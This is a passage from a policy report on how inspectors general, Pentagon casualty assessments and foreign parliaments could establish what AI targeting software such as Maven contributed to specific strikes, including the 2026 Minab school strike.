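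### Inquiries into particular operations

Inspectors general can also reconstruct an operation. In March 2025 Hegseth described coming strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, in a Signal group that accidentally included the editor of The Atlantic. The Republican chairman and the top Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an inquiry, which DoD OIG announced that spring and completed in December.

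The evaluators compared Hegseth's messages with a classified Central Command email and found that he had sent the number of crewed aircraft and their strike times over an unapproved network two to four hours before the strikes. They concluded that sending this information broke department rules and could have endangered pilots if an enemy had seen it. They also accepted that, as secretary, he had authority to decide what was classified.

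The evaluators in the Signal case did not need to second-guess the strikes. A strike that involved AI would call for the same method. An evaluator could compare the time when Maven proposed a target with the time when an officer approved it, and check what other intelligence the officer opened in between.

The same inquiry also showed two weaknesses. Hegseth declined an interview but sent a written statement. His phone held only some of the messages because the app had deleted the rest, so the evaluators relied on the transcript that The Atlantic had published. If Maven had not saved its logs, there would be no published copy, and an inspector general would have only the memories of officers who had approved hundreds of targets that month.

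The boat strikes may provide a better test. On May 11, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general opened an evaluation of Southern Command's joint targeting cycle, according to DoW OIG's *Project Announcements*. Southern Command has Maven, so evaluators who followed the cycle from start to finish would have to find out whether the staff used it and in which phases. The project's title does not mention AI, so any coverage of it will depend on what the evaluators decide to ask.

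Inspectors general also publish quarterly reports on the boat campaign. In November 2026, the USAID Office of Inspector General's list of recent publications included a July to September report on Operation Southern Spear, the mission that includes the boat strikes. The list had no report on Iran for that quarter, although fighting there had resumed in July.

### Independence after the 2025 dismissals

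These powers are less useful if inspectors general fear for their jobs. On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, in emails that cited "changing priorities". Trump called such dismissals common and said that some of the officials had been unfair or had not done their jobs. The Justice Department argued in court that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will. Ronald Reagan had also dismissed the serving inspectors general in 1981, though he later rehired several.

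Critics replied that the law had changed since then. A 2022 statute requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that Trump could give notice and remove them again. *Undoing Accountability*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more removals by Trump than by all other presidents combined and describes them as part of a strategy to weaken the offices.

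In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, Hegseth said that the inspector general process had been "weaponized" in favor of complainers and poor performers. He ordered changes to how it handles complaints. Frivolous complaints can stall an officer's career, but Hegseth was also the subject of the Signal inquiry, which was still open when he gave the speech.

The Pentagon inspector general's office has continued to produce unwelcome work. Under an acting inspector general it criticized the secretary by name, and after the Senate confirmed Moring in December 2025, as The Hill reported, it opened the evaluation of Southern Command's targeting. The other two offices that oversee the Iran campaign had acting heads when the first quarterly report came out, and acting heads are easier to replace.

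Pressure on an inspector general would probably affect the choice of subjects more than the findings. An evaluator who altered a conclusion would leave evidence in drafts and among angry colleagues, but one who left AI out of a quarterly report on Iran would only be using the discretion the law allows. The omission of targeting could equally reflect habit, because lead inspector general reports usually concentrate on money, personnel and diplomacy. Congress can reduce this uncertainty by specifying what the reports must cover.

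### What an inquiry into AI targeting could establish

The table assumes that an inspector general examined a sample of strikes, that Hegseth did not block the work, and that the software saved a record of its activity.

| Question | Evidence an inspector general could use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Software accounts, system logs | A firm answer |
| At which step? | Logs, staff procedures, interviews | A firm answer for most strikes |
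| What did people do with its output? | Times of proposal and approval, files opened, rejected recommendations, interviews | A good answer, though a log can't show how carefully someone read a file |
| Did it change what was struck or who was harmed? | Older target lists, other intelligence, damage assessments | An answer for some strikes, a judgment for the rest |

The last question is easier to answer for some targets than for others. If planners had listed a missile base years before Maven existed, the software probably did not cause the attack on it, though it may have changed the timing. If a building was first recorded as a target when Maven detected it, the software probably mattered. An evaluator could sort a sample of targets this way and report the share in each group, which would give Congress more information than the total of 13,000 targets that officials have publicized.

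A congressional committee can request an inspector general's inquiry without passing a binding law. In May 2026 the inspector general opened an evaluation of child abuse cases at a military child care center because a committee report on a defense spending bill had called for it. Appropriators could add a similar request about AI in targeting to the report on their next bill. The request would be more useful if it specified that the evaluators choose which strikes to examine, that the sample include strikes that harmed civilians, and that the public version give totals even if the case files stay classified.

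The Signal inquiry took eight months to examine one group chat. An evaluation of the use of AI in a sample of strikes would take at least as long, so a report requested now would probably arrive after the committees had written most of the fiscal 2028 defense bills.

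## Can a strike investigation establish what AI contributed?

A command can examine its own strikes without waiting for an inspector general. When someone reports that an attack killed civilians, Pentagon policy directs the command to assess the report, and the secretary of defense must send Congress the results each year. Because these assessments start with reported deaths, they ought to be the best way to learn whether AI changed who was harmed.

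### The yearly casualty report

Section 1057 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2018 requires a report to the congressional defense committees by May 1 each year on civilian casualties from American operations in the preceding year. The Pentagon released the report on 2022 almost a year late, according to The Nation (2024). The committees received the report on 2024 in 2025. The report on 2025 has a file date of August 6, 2026, about three months after the deadline, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon had sent it to members of the armed services committees. The reports on 2024 and 2025 are both public.

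The Department of War's latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) has a table listing each incident's date, location, type of operation ("air" or "ground"), and numbers of civilians injured and killed. A paragraph on each incident adds the authority for the strike, the sources the assessors used, and whether they interviewed witnesses or visited the site. For the Yemen strikes, it also gives the decision on paying the victims' families. The report has no field for software or for how the staff chose the target.

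The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the paragraph below it reverses the numbers. The totals match the table. The Pentagon estimated that the whole report cost about $2,450, which suggests that little effort went into it.

The Pentagon's definitions also limit the report to harm from weapons that Americans operated, no matter who planned the strike. If an ally bombed a building that American software had proposed as a target, the deaths would not appear. The report also excludes people the Pentagon does not regard as protected civilians. Southern Command found no civilian casualties in its region in 2025, the year the boat strikes began, but Just Security counted more than 200 civilians killed in that campaign by July 2026. Airwars, a group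 that tracks civilian harm, notes that the Pentagon's totals have consistently been far below its own.

One entry in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) shows what goes unrecorded because of the missing field. In it, officials acknowledged that an air strike at Al Qaim, Iraq, killed one man on the night of February 2, 2024. American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Al Qaim entry lists intelligence reporting, imagery and open sources, but not Maven.

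Airwars and The Independent identified the dead man as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and asked whether AI had caused the mistake. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) points out that the two answers seem to conflict. The second is more worrying for Congress because it means the military could not answer even the first of the four questions after finishing its investigation.

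### How a command investigates

A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 sets out the procedure:

1. A civilian harm assessment cell at the command receives a report, which may come from its own pilots, a news article, an aid group or social media.
2. The cell compares the date, time and place with records of American operations. If nothing matches, it can recommend closing the case.
3. If something matches, assessors review planning data, surveillance video and outside evidence, and decide whether American forces "more likely than not" caused the harm.
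4. The commander can also order a command investigation, which goes deeper, if the case is complex, involves possible misconduct or leaves questions that the assessment could not answer.

The instruction lists identifying and documenting the causes of harm among the purposes of an assessment, and it requires the department to archive accurate data on its operations as far as practicable. An assessor who asked what Maven had displayed would therefore be following existing policy. In practice, assessors concentrate on whether civilians died. Airwars has reviewed many of these assessments, including more than 1,000 that the military released to the New York Times in 2022, and found that they had not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

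The Pentagon has also cut the staff who support this work. It hired about 166 people across the department after a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Under Hegseth it eliminated the positions and shut the institutions, according to Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. The second claim is slightly overstated. The administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but a law requires the center to exist, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In 2026 the Pentagon still filed the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), covering the year to September 2025. Just Security more accurately describes the policies as surviving on paper with far fewer resources.

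By February 1, 2026, some nine months after the April strikes in Yemen, Central Command had concluded that three strikes harmed civilians and was still assessing 15 other incidents. An official told The Intercept that the backlog did not "bode well for the war in Iran." The Iran campaign involved thousands of strikes, and the casualty report on them is not due to Congress until May 1, 2027.

### The school in Minab

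On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them aged 7 to 12. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third followed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the source of this account, reports at least 165 deaths.

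Other counts differ. Iranian officials have said that the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published a count.

The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. Commercial satellite images showed the changes, and the school had a website. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's main target database, still labeled the building as part of the base, and Central Command reportedly relied on that label when it drew up the target's coordinates.

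The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no connection to the target database, and that nobody updated the database although staff reviewed the building several times. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes the report, it is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional step that checks the intelligence behind a target.

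The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. Images from about 2019 would already have shown a separate school, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Someone either misread the images or did not check for changes.

In July, CNN reported a second failure. Three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this had contributed directly to the strike. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the software gave useful warnings and people overrode them. The warnings may not have involved AI, since comparing a date with a limit takes only simple code.

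The claim that AI was to blame has weaker support. O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Former officials interviewed in March for Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gave the opposite account. They said the base had probably been on a list compiled over decades, that people would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. They were explaining how the process normally works, and some may have wanted to protect programs they had helped build. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but no public record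 contradicts it.

The table separates what is well supported from what is only alleged.

| Claim | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | A reported preliminary finding, fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door; no other country in the war is known to use them | Strong, though Trump doubts it and the Pentagon has published no finding |
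| Staff used outdated intelligence | Sources speaking to several news organizations | Strong, but unofficial |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | The Los Angeles Times | Plausible, from one newspaper's reporting |
| Officials bypassed warnings about old data | Three sources speaking to CNN | Plausible, from one network's reporting |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Press reports citing officials; former officials dispute it | Contested |
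| Software proposed the building as a target | None either way | Unknown |

The Pentagon has published nothing from its inquiry. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. In May, Admiral Cooper testified that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Trump said on June 24, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote in July to ask for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent another such strike, and that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. On November 26, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that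 the findings were still unreleased.

### What records would settle it

Suppose that the committees obtained the complete file. To answer the four questions for this one strike, they would need seven kinds of record.

| Record | Question it helps answer | What it could settle about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| The software and model version in use | Was AI used? | Whether Claude, another model or none handled this target |
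| The input data, with dates | At which step? | Whether the old label entered the system from the database, and how old the images were |
| The recommendation and its confidence score | At which step? | Whether the software proposed the building or only displayed a target already on the list |
| What the operator saw | What did people do with the output? | Whether a warning about old data appeared, and on whose screen |
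| Time spent on the target | What did people do with the output? | Whether anyone could have compared old and new images |
| Changes people made | What did people do with the output? | Who dismissed the warning, and the reason given |
| The approver, and the file the approver read | What did people do with the output? | Whether the commander knew the age of the intelligence |

Some of these records are hard to keep. Companies replace models often, and a large language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an investigator who reran the software a year later might get a different result. The system therefore has to save the original output. It also has to save its settings, because users can change them. Palantir's tool for checking whether civilians are near a target always searches the military's list of protected sites, but users choose the other data to search, the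 distance from the target and the number of checks. The list can also be out of date. If it omitted the school at Minab, a check there could have found no problem, and a log that recorded only "check passed" would mislead the investigator.

Other records partly exist. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label had stayed with the target into the strike file, a spokesperson asked about Al Qaim could have looked up the answer.

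The military would also have to keep the records for years. In its latest casualty report, the Pentagon added eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from a strike in Somalia that April. Assessors found the Somali victim, a teenager, by reviewing old footage with new methods after civil society groups sent in information. Logs deleted after a year would not have helped in either case. Several bills would require the Pentagon to keep records of AI-assisted decisions, though Just Security finds little in them about which information to keep.

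### What the pace of targeting can show

Without the files, critics have pointed to the speed of the campaign, which averaged one target every 86 seconds on the first day. But a headquarters divides the work among teams. If 20 teams had shared the first day's 1,000 targets around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. If they had done the same work over the 48 hours before the attack, they would have had almost an hour per target. The real number of teams is not public.

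Half an hour is enough time to compare two satellite images, but probably not enough to find out who uses a building. Teams would quickly have less time for each decision if commanders asked for more decisions. The geospatial agency's former director said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, the same 20 teams would have 72 seconds for each decision.

The average is even less informative about targets that planners had prepared in advance. The missiles hit Minab on the opening morning, so officers had chosen the target before the 24 hours began. Staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the mistake. More time on the day might not have helped, because the reviewers were working from the same wrong label. Officers also cannot blame the pace of battle for the failure, because they had years to check a fixed building.

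The pace of strikes becomes better evidence of AI's contribution as a war goes on. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted. Once a list runs out, forces that keep striking need new targets, and staff are more likely to find these with software and to have only days or hours to check them. A Washington Post investigation found that the Israeli military used AI to generate targets in Gaza after it had used up its prewar list. Investigators looking for AI's influence in Iran would probably learn more from strikes in July and later than from those on the first day.

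### Why full records would not settle everything

A log can show that an officer approved a recommendation, but not why. The approval looks the same whether the officer examined the evidence and agreed or simply trusted the machine. The time spent and the files opened only partly help to distinguish the two. In the clearest cases, the people involved admit that they relied on the machine. An Israeli intelligence source, speaking of a system called Lavender that flagged suspected Hamas members, said he gave each target 20 seconds and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

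Experts can disagree about automation bias even after a long official investigation. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crootof largely blames automation bias, because the ship's combat system marked the plane with the symbol for a fighter and the crew believed it despite contradictory data. O'Connor points out that the investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Both can be true, because a crew under stress is prone to defer to a symbol on a screen. But the first account would lead to changing the display, and the second to changing the training or the mission.

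Before a war, a command could use exercises to measure how much its staff defer to AI recommendations. It could plant wrong recommendations among the good ones and count how many the staff caught. Investigators could use the result to judge how much weight to give a person's approval of a target, though it would not prove what one officer did in a given strike.

Even if investigators knew exactly how far the staff had trusted the software, they would still have to judge what would have happened without it, or with more of it, and no record can show that. At Minab there are at least three plausible answers. Officers might have hit the school anyway, because the database had the wrong label for it and the base was an obvious target. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with no AI involved, reportedly because of an outdated map. A smaller, slower staff might have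 drawn up a shorter list for the first day that left out the school, or had more time to check it. More AI might also have prevented the strike, as Albergotti's sources suggest, by comparing images or finding the school's website.

Comparing many strikes avoids part of the problem. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. If the Pentagon had the same figure for strikes that used Maven, Congress could see whether such mistakes had become more or less common. But commanders give software different work from what they give people, such as moving targets, so the comparison would have to be between similar strikes. It would also need a reliable count of the civilians killed, which depends on the assessment offices that the Pentagon has cut. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told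 O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward.

Investigators of a single strike could report whether the software introduced the mistake, passed on one already in the data, missed a sign it should have caught, or gave people less time to catch the mistake. These are narrower questions than whether AI caused the deaths. At Minab, the public evidence points most strongly to a mistake that was in the database long before the war. The findings that Central Command has had since April should cover whether Maven repeated that mistake and how its users responded.

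## How do legislatures outside the United States oversee military AI?

Other parliaments have had no more success than Congress in finding out what AI contributed to a strike, although some have powers that Congress lacks. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, must approve combat deployments, and its budget committee votes on every large arms contract. The Dutch constitution requires ministers to answer questions from any member of parliament. In Britain and Israel, the government can go to war without a parliamentary vote, and Israeli lawmakers oversee the army mostly in secret.

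| Country | Who approves the use of force | What the government must report | How parliament approves arms purchases | What the public has learned about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The government, which by custom usually lets the House of Commons debate first | No law requires a report; ministers make statements and answer questions | It votes on the yearly budget, not on contracts | General policy, and a House of Lords inquiry into AI weapons |
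| Germany | The Bundestag | A detailed request beforehand, then regular updates | The budget committee votes on each contract above €25 million | Details of AI-supported attack drones, including spending limits |
| Netherlands | The government, after informing parliament | A letter beforehand, and prompt notice of investigations into civilian deaths | It votes on the budget and receives letters about large projects | The AI budget, the use of Palantir software, and little about how forces use it |
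| Israel | The government | Notice to a Knesset committee, which usually meets in secret | A joint committee approves the detailed defense budget in secret | Reports by journalists, and the army's replies |

### What parliaments learn before an operation

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send soldiers into armed operations, and a 2005 law set out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the capabilities of the forces, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag accepts or rejects the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent during the operation. In an emergency, the government may act first and ask for consent afterward.

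The word "capabilities" in the German law gives members an opening to ask about targeting software, which the American war powers report does not. But the government can meet the requirement by listing reconnaissance aircraft and field hospitals, without describing how a staff picks targets. The German test is also harder to evade with remote weapons, because it depends on whether soldiers are involved in an armed operation, even if the enemy cannot shoot back.

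Article 100 of the Dutch constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it sends forces abroad to uphold the international legal order, unless compelling reasons prevent it. Parliament has no formal veto, but cabinets seek broad support. In September 2014, the cabinet announced in an Article 100 letter that it would send six F-16s, up to 250 personnel and 130 trainers to join the campaign against the Islamic State. The cabinet did not call the campaign a war, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2025) conceded in a March 2025 letter that the cabinet should have done so.

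Since 2022 these letters have included a standard passage on the risk of civilian deaths. In the 2025 letter the cabinet also promised to tell parliament when Dutch forces would depend on intelligence they could not examine themselves. This is the nearest any of the four countries has come to a duty to disclose, before an operation, how its forces will get their targets. The cabinet did not mention AI, but relying on an American target list compiled with the help of software would be a clear case of such dependence.

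British law lets ministers use military force without a vote in Parliament, under the royal prerogative, a set of powers inherited from the Crown. Since the 2003 vote on invading Iraq, governments have accepted a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate first, except in emergencies. In 2013 members voted against bombing Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron dropped the plan. But ministers ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 and on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024 without a prior vote, and explained them to the Commons afterward.

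In Israel, only the government, or a committee of ministers acting for it, can decide to start a war. The government must then notify the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, as soon as possible. The notice does not have to cover targeting methods.

### Germany's votes on attack drones

The German defense ministry must submit every contract worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee for a vote before signing it. In its 2023 press release *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*, the ministry counted 40 such proposals so far that year, which allowed it to sign contracts worth more than €26 billion.

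On February 25, 2026, the committee approved the German military's first attack drones, the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark Defence, two German start-ups, for about €270 million each. Both are loitering munitions, which fly to an area, circle and crash into a target with a warhead. Their sensors and AI propose targets to a human operator, who approves the attack, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). The Pentagon would probably classify a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous, so it would need no senior review and would not appear in the yearly report to Congress. The Bundestag had to vote on the purchases only because of their price.

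The committee attached several conditions:

- It capped spending at €1 billion per company. The ministry's plans would have allowed up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026).
- The ministry must return for fresh approval before exceeding the cap.
- It must report to lawmakers on progress, because soldiers will test the drones and train with them at the same time.
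- The government can cancel if a manufacturer fails the qualification tests.

In their proposal, the German lawmakers warned that "without parliamentary control" the defence ministry could in effect commit billions for years. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the committee used a binding resolution. The ministry therefore has to follow the cap, whereas the Pentagon can treat instructions in a committee report as advice.

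The members had reason to be careful. In trials in October 2025, all 17 test flights of Helsing's HX-2 succeeded, but the Virtus missed in all four of its attempts, DroneXL reported. A briefing from Kyiv reportedly warned that Russian jamming had cut the HX-2's hit rate in Ukraine to 36 percent, which Helsing denied. The two companies still received equal first orders. Members plan to direct later money to whichever products work best, so they will have a reason to demand test results at the next vote.

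The published conditions concern cost, progress and technical quality. None covers how long an operator must look at a proposed target, how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, or what records the drone keeps. The qualification tests may cover accuracy, but nobody has published the criteria. Before the vote, a critic at the German antimilitarist group IMI (2026) complained that the public debate was about whether the drones worked, and that there was hardly any political discussion of whether to buy them at all. Much of the remaining argument was about the American investor Peter Thiel, who owns a small share of Stark.

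The committee also had little time. The Bundestag's agenda for that day listed 25 items, including six defense contracts above the threshold, and one of the two drone proposals was marked restricted (Bundestag, 2026). Five members, one from each parliamentary group, studied the contracts for the committee. On April 15 the committee approved a third drone, Rheinmetall's FV-014 (Janes, 2026). Shortly before the vote, the newspaper junge Welt, citing *Der Spiegel*, reported that the government had not yet told members the price or the number of drones.

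The drones will go first to a German brigade in Lithuania. The Bundestag did not have to approve that posting as a combat deployment, because the soldiers are there to deter an attack. The budget vote was therefore the only vote in which members had to decide whether to put these weapons near the Russian border.

A price threshold works for hardware but can miss software. A targeting program might cost less than €25 million a year, or arrive as an update to a system the committee has already approved. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so officers from member countries can use it even though their parliaments never voted on the contract.

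Parliaments in the other three countries have less control over contracts. British members of parliament approve the defense budget as a whole, and their committees examine major purchases, often after ministers have made the main decisions. Dutch ministers write to parliament about large projects, but they are raising the thresholds for these letters to speed up buying. In 2026 the Dutch government told parliament in advance that it would join an American program for uncrewed combat aircraft, and described the advance notice as an exception. In answers to members' questions the day before it planned to sign, the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) corrected the price range it had given parliament from €50–100 million to €50–250 million.

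### What ministers say when members ask about AI

Britain held the most thorough parliamentary inquiry into AI weapons in any of the four countries. In December 2023, after a year's work, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*. The report contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. The committee wanted human control at every stage from a weapon's design to its use. It also called for Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, as UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* explains.

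Ministers replied in February 2024 that the call for caution already "mirrors the MoD's approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. They declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. When the Lords debated the report in April, a defense minister repeated that the government agreed with the advice to be careful (House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). Without a definition, members cannot ask for a list of the forces' autonomous weapons like the one Congress asked for in its yearly reporting law.

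Britain's defense ministry issued a directive on "dependable" AI in November 2024, which makes named senior officers responsible for how their organizations use it. Ministers can change the directive without a vote. The Commons Defence Committee's January 2025 report on AI concentrated on skills, industry and the ministry's slow progress. In its defense review that June, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons much as Maven does. British lawmakers have so far examined mostly weapons and industrial policy, and they will need to ask about targeting software before the web is due.

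Dutch members of parliament have asked more directly. Under Article 68 of the constitution, ministers must provide information that a single member requests, unless this would harm the interests of the state. In the spring of 2026, senators asked what a reported Dutch trial of the Maven Smart System involved, when it would begin and end, and how the government would protect privacy and democratic control. Ministers replied on May 21 in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), which put that year's central budget for AI and autonomous systems at €76.2 million. They refused to describe the trial, citing operational security, but promised that it would comply with the law. They offered confidential annexes and briefings for sensitive subjects generally.

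More information followed within weeks, after questions in the House of Representatives. In a letter of June 29, the state secretary called AI decision-support systems the backbone of every mission. He wrote that the forces would go on using Palantir's software until the basis of a European replacement was ready, which he expected in mid-2028. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) set out three safeguards in the letter:

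1. Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and a security clearance may enter the network.
2. The data stay under Dutch control on servers in the Netherlands.
3. Palantir's staff take no part in operations and see only information about the data, such as usage statistics.

These rules protect the Netherlands from its supplier, but they don't protect civilians whom the software wrongly flags, because they don't cover how soldiers must check its output. Members of parliament have also mostly pressed the government about the supplier. On July 2, *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) proposed ending all use of Palantir within two years in favor of a European system, though such a system could make the same targeting mistakes.

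The Dutch government has publicly confirmed, in answer to ordinary parliamentary questions, that its forces use AI decision support, and has named the company that supplies it. The American lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 appear to have received no public answer. When a government has a duty to answer individual members, they get a reply on the record that they can challenge, even if it is a refusal.

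### What the Dutch changed after Hawija

On the night of June 2, 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives blew up with far more force than planners had expected and killed at least 70 civilians. The American-led coalition had selected the target, and a commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager later found that the Dutch had relied entirely on American intelligence. They had too few experts at the headquarters to test it.

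In a report the next morning, the Dutch commander ticked "no" when asked whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had not seen "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). That answer kept other checks from starting. The government gave parliament wrong and incomplete information, and the public learned only in 2019, from journalists, that the Dutch were responsible. In 2025 the ministry found video of the damage, footage the military had said no longer existed.

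The cabinet has since accepted that it should have told parliament as soon as anyone suspected civilian deaths, even without proof. The procedure now works as follows:

1. The ministry receives a report of harm, which anyone can submit through its website, and makes an initial assessment.
2. If it opens an internal investigation, it must tell parliament within a week.
3. It must report the outcome within a month of finishing.
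4. Parliament also receives a list, at least once a year, of reports that did not lead to an investigation.

These notices are public unless secrecy is strictly necessary. The ministry must also consider before, during and after each operation whether it can release more information. These commitments rest on agreements with parliament rather than a statute, so a later government could weaken them more easily than it could weaken a law.

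The ministry first applied the one-week rule to a March 2016 air strike on a university building in Mosul. It opened an investigation in March 2023, after reports by Dutch news organizations, and published a detailed account three years later. Dutch aircraft had killed seven civilians: two men, four women and a child. Investigators visited the site, interviewed survivors and found that the Americans had last updated the intelligence seven weeks before the attack. By the time of the attack, Islamic State members seemed to have left and two families were moving out. Seven weeks was within the coalition's limit on the age of intelligence, which is still secret, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

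The Pentagon has published no such finding about the school in Minab. The Dutch account does not cover AI, but it shows that a government can disclose the main intelligence failure behind a strike while keeping its targeting rules secret. The account took ten years and began only because journalists had found the victims.

The same method would be harder to apply to AI. In the Mosul case, the American military had dismissed an earlier report of civilian deaths without telling the Dutch, and it still calls the allegation "non-credible". If an American system proposed a target to a Dutch pilot, the ministry would need American records to confirm it. The cabinet has said that it cannot make access to such records a condition of joining a coalition, because it could then join almost none. The ministry could still record what it knows about the software involved by adding a field to a new database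 it is considering, which would cover the decision to strike, the choice of weapon and the result.

Britain has no comparable process. Just Security reports that its defense ministry recently acknowledged having no procedures for tracking or investigating civilian harm, on the grounds that it has seen no evidence of such harm. Without an investigation, members of parliament have no official account of a strike that could show whether AI was used.

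### Israel's secret oversight and Lavender

The best-known reports about AI in targeting concern Israel, whose parliament has made none of them public. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, described how the army had used Lavender in Gaza. It relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, as summarized in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, the process had four steps:

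1. The army collected surveillance data on people in Gaza.
2. Lavender compared each person with known militants and gave a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that he was one too.
3. Soldiers entered the people it selected into "Where's Daddy?" to learn when they came home.
4. An officer approved the bombing, often after confirming only that the target was a man.

The officers said that Lavender had marked more than 30,000 people and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If both figures are right, roughly 3,000 of those people were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The 10 percent also depends on how the army defined a militant. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, pointed out that broad criteria, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a suspect or moving house often, would hide many more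 mistakes.

The army replied that the magazine had exaggerated. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources, not a list of people to attack. The dispute is about how people used the output, which outsiders cannot settle without the records. The army has acknowledged that it uses AI to speed up targeting. According to Rosen, Israel struck about 25,000 targets in the first two months of the war, more than four times as many as in its previous wars in Gaza.

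The Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee could have asked for those records. It can hear commanders in closed session during a war, which gives it a better chance than the German or Dutch parliament of learning operational details in time to affect them. Members cannot repeat secret testimony in open debate, so Israeli voters can't tell whether the committee investigated the reports about Lavender, accepted the army's explanation or never raised the matter.

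None of the four parliaments appears to have published an official account of AI's part in any specific strike. Even the Lavender reports describe a system and its routine use more than the records of any single attack. A member of the Dutch parliament could ask about AI's role in a named strike, and the minister would have to answer or explain the refusal. The minister might not know the answer, however, if the United States supplied the target.

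## What reforms have been proposed, and what would they reveal?

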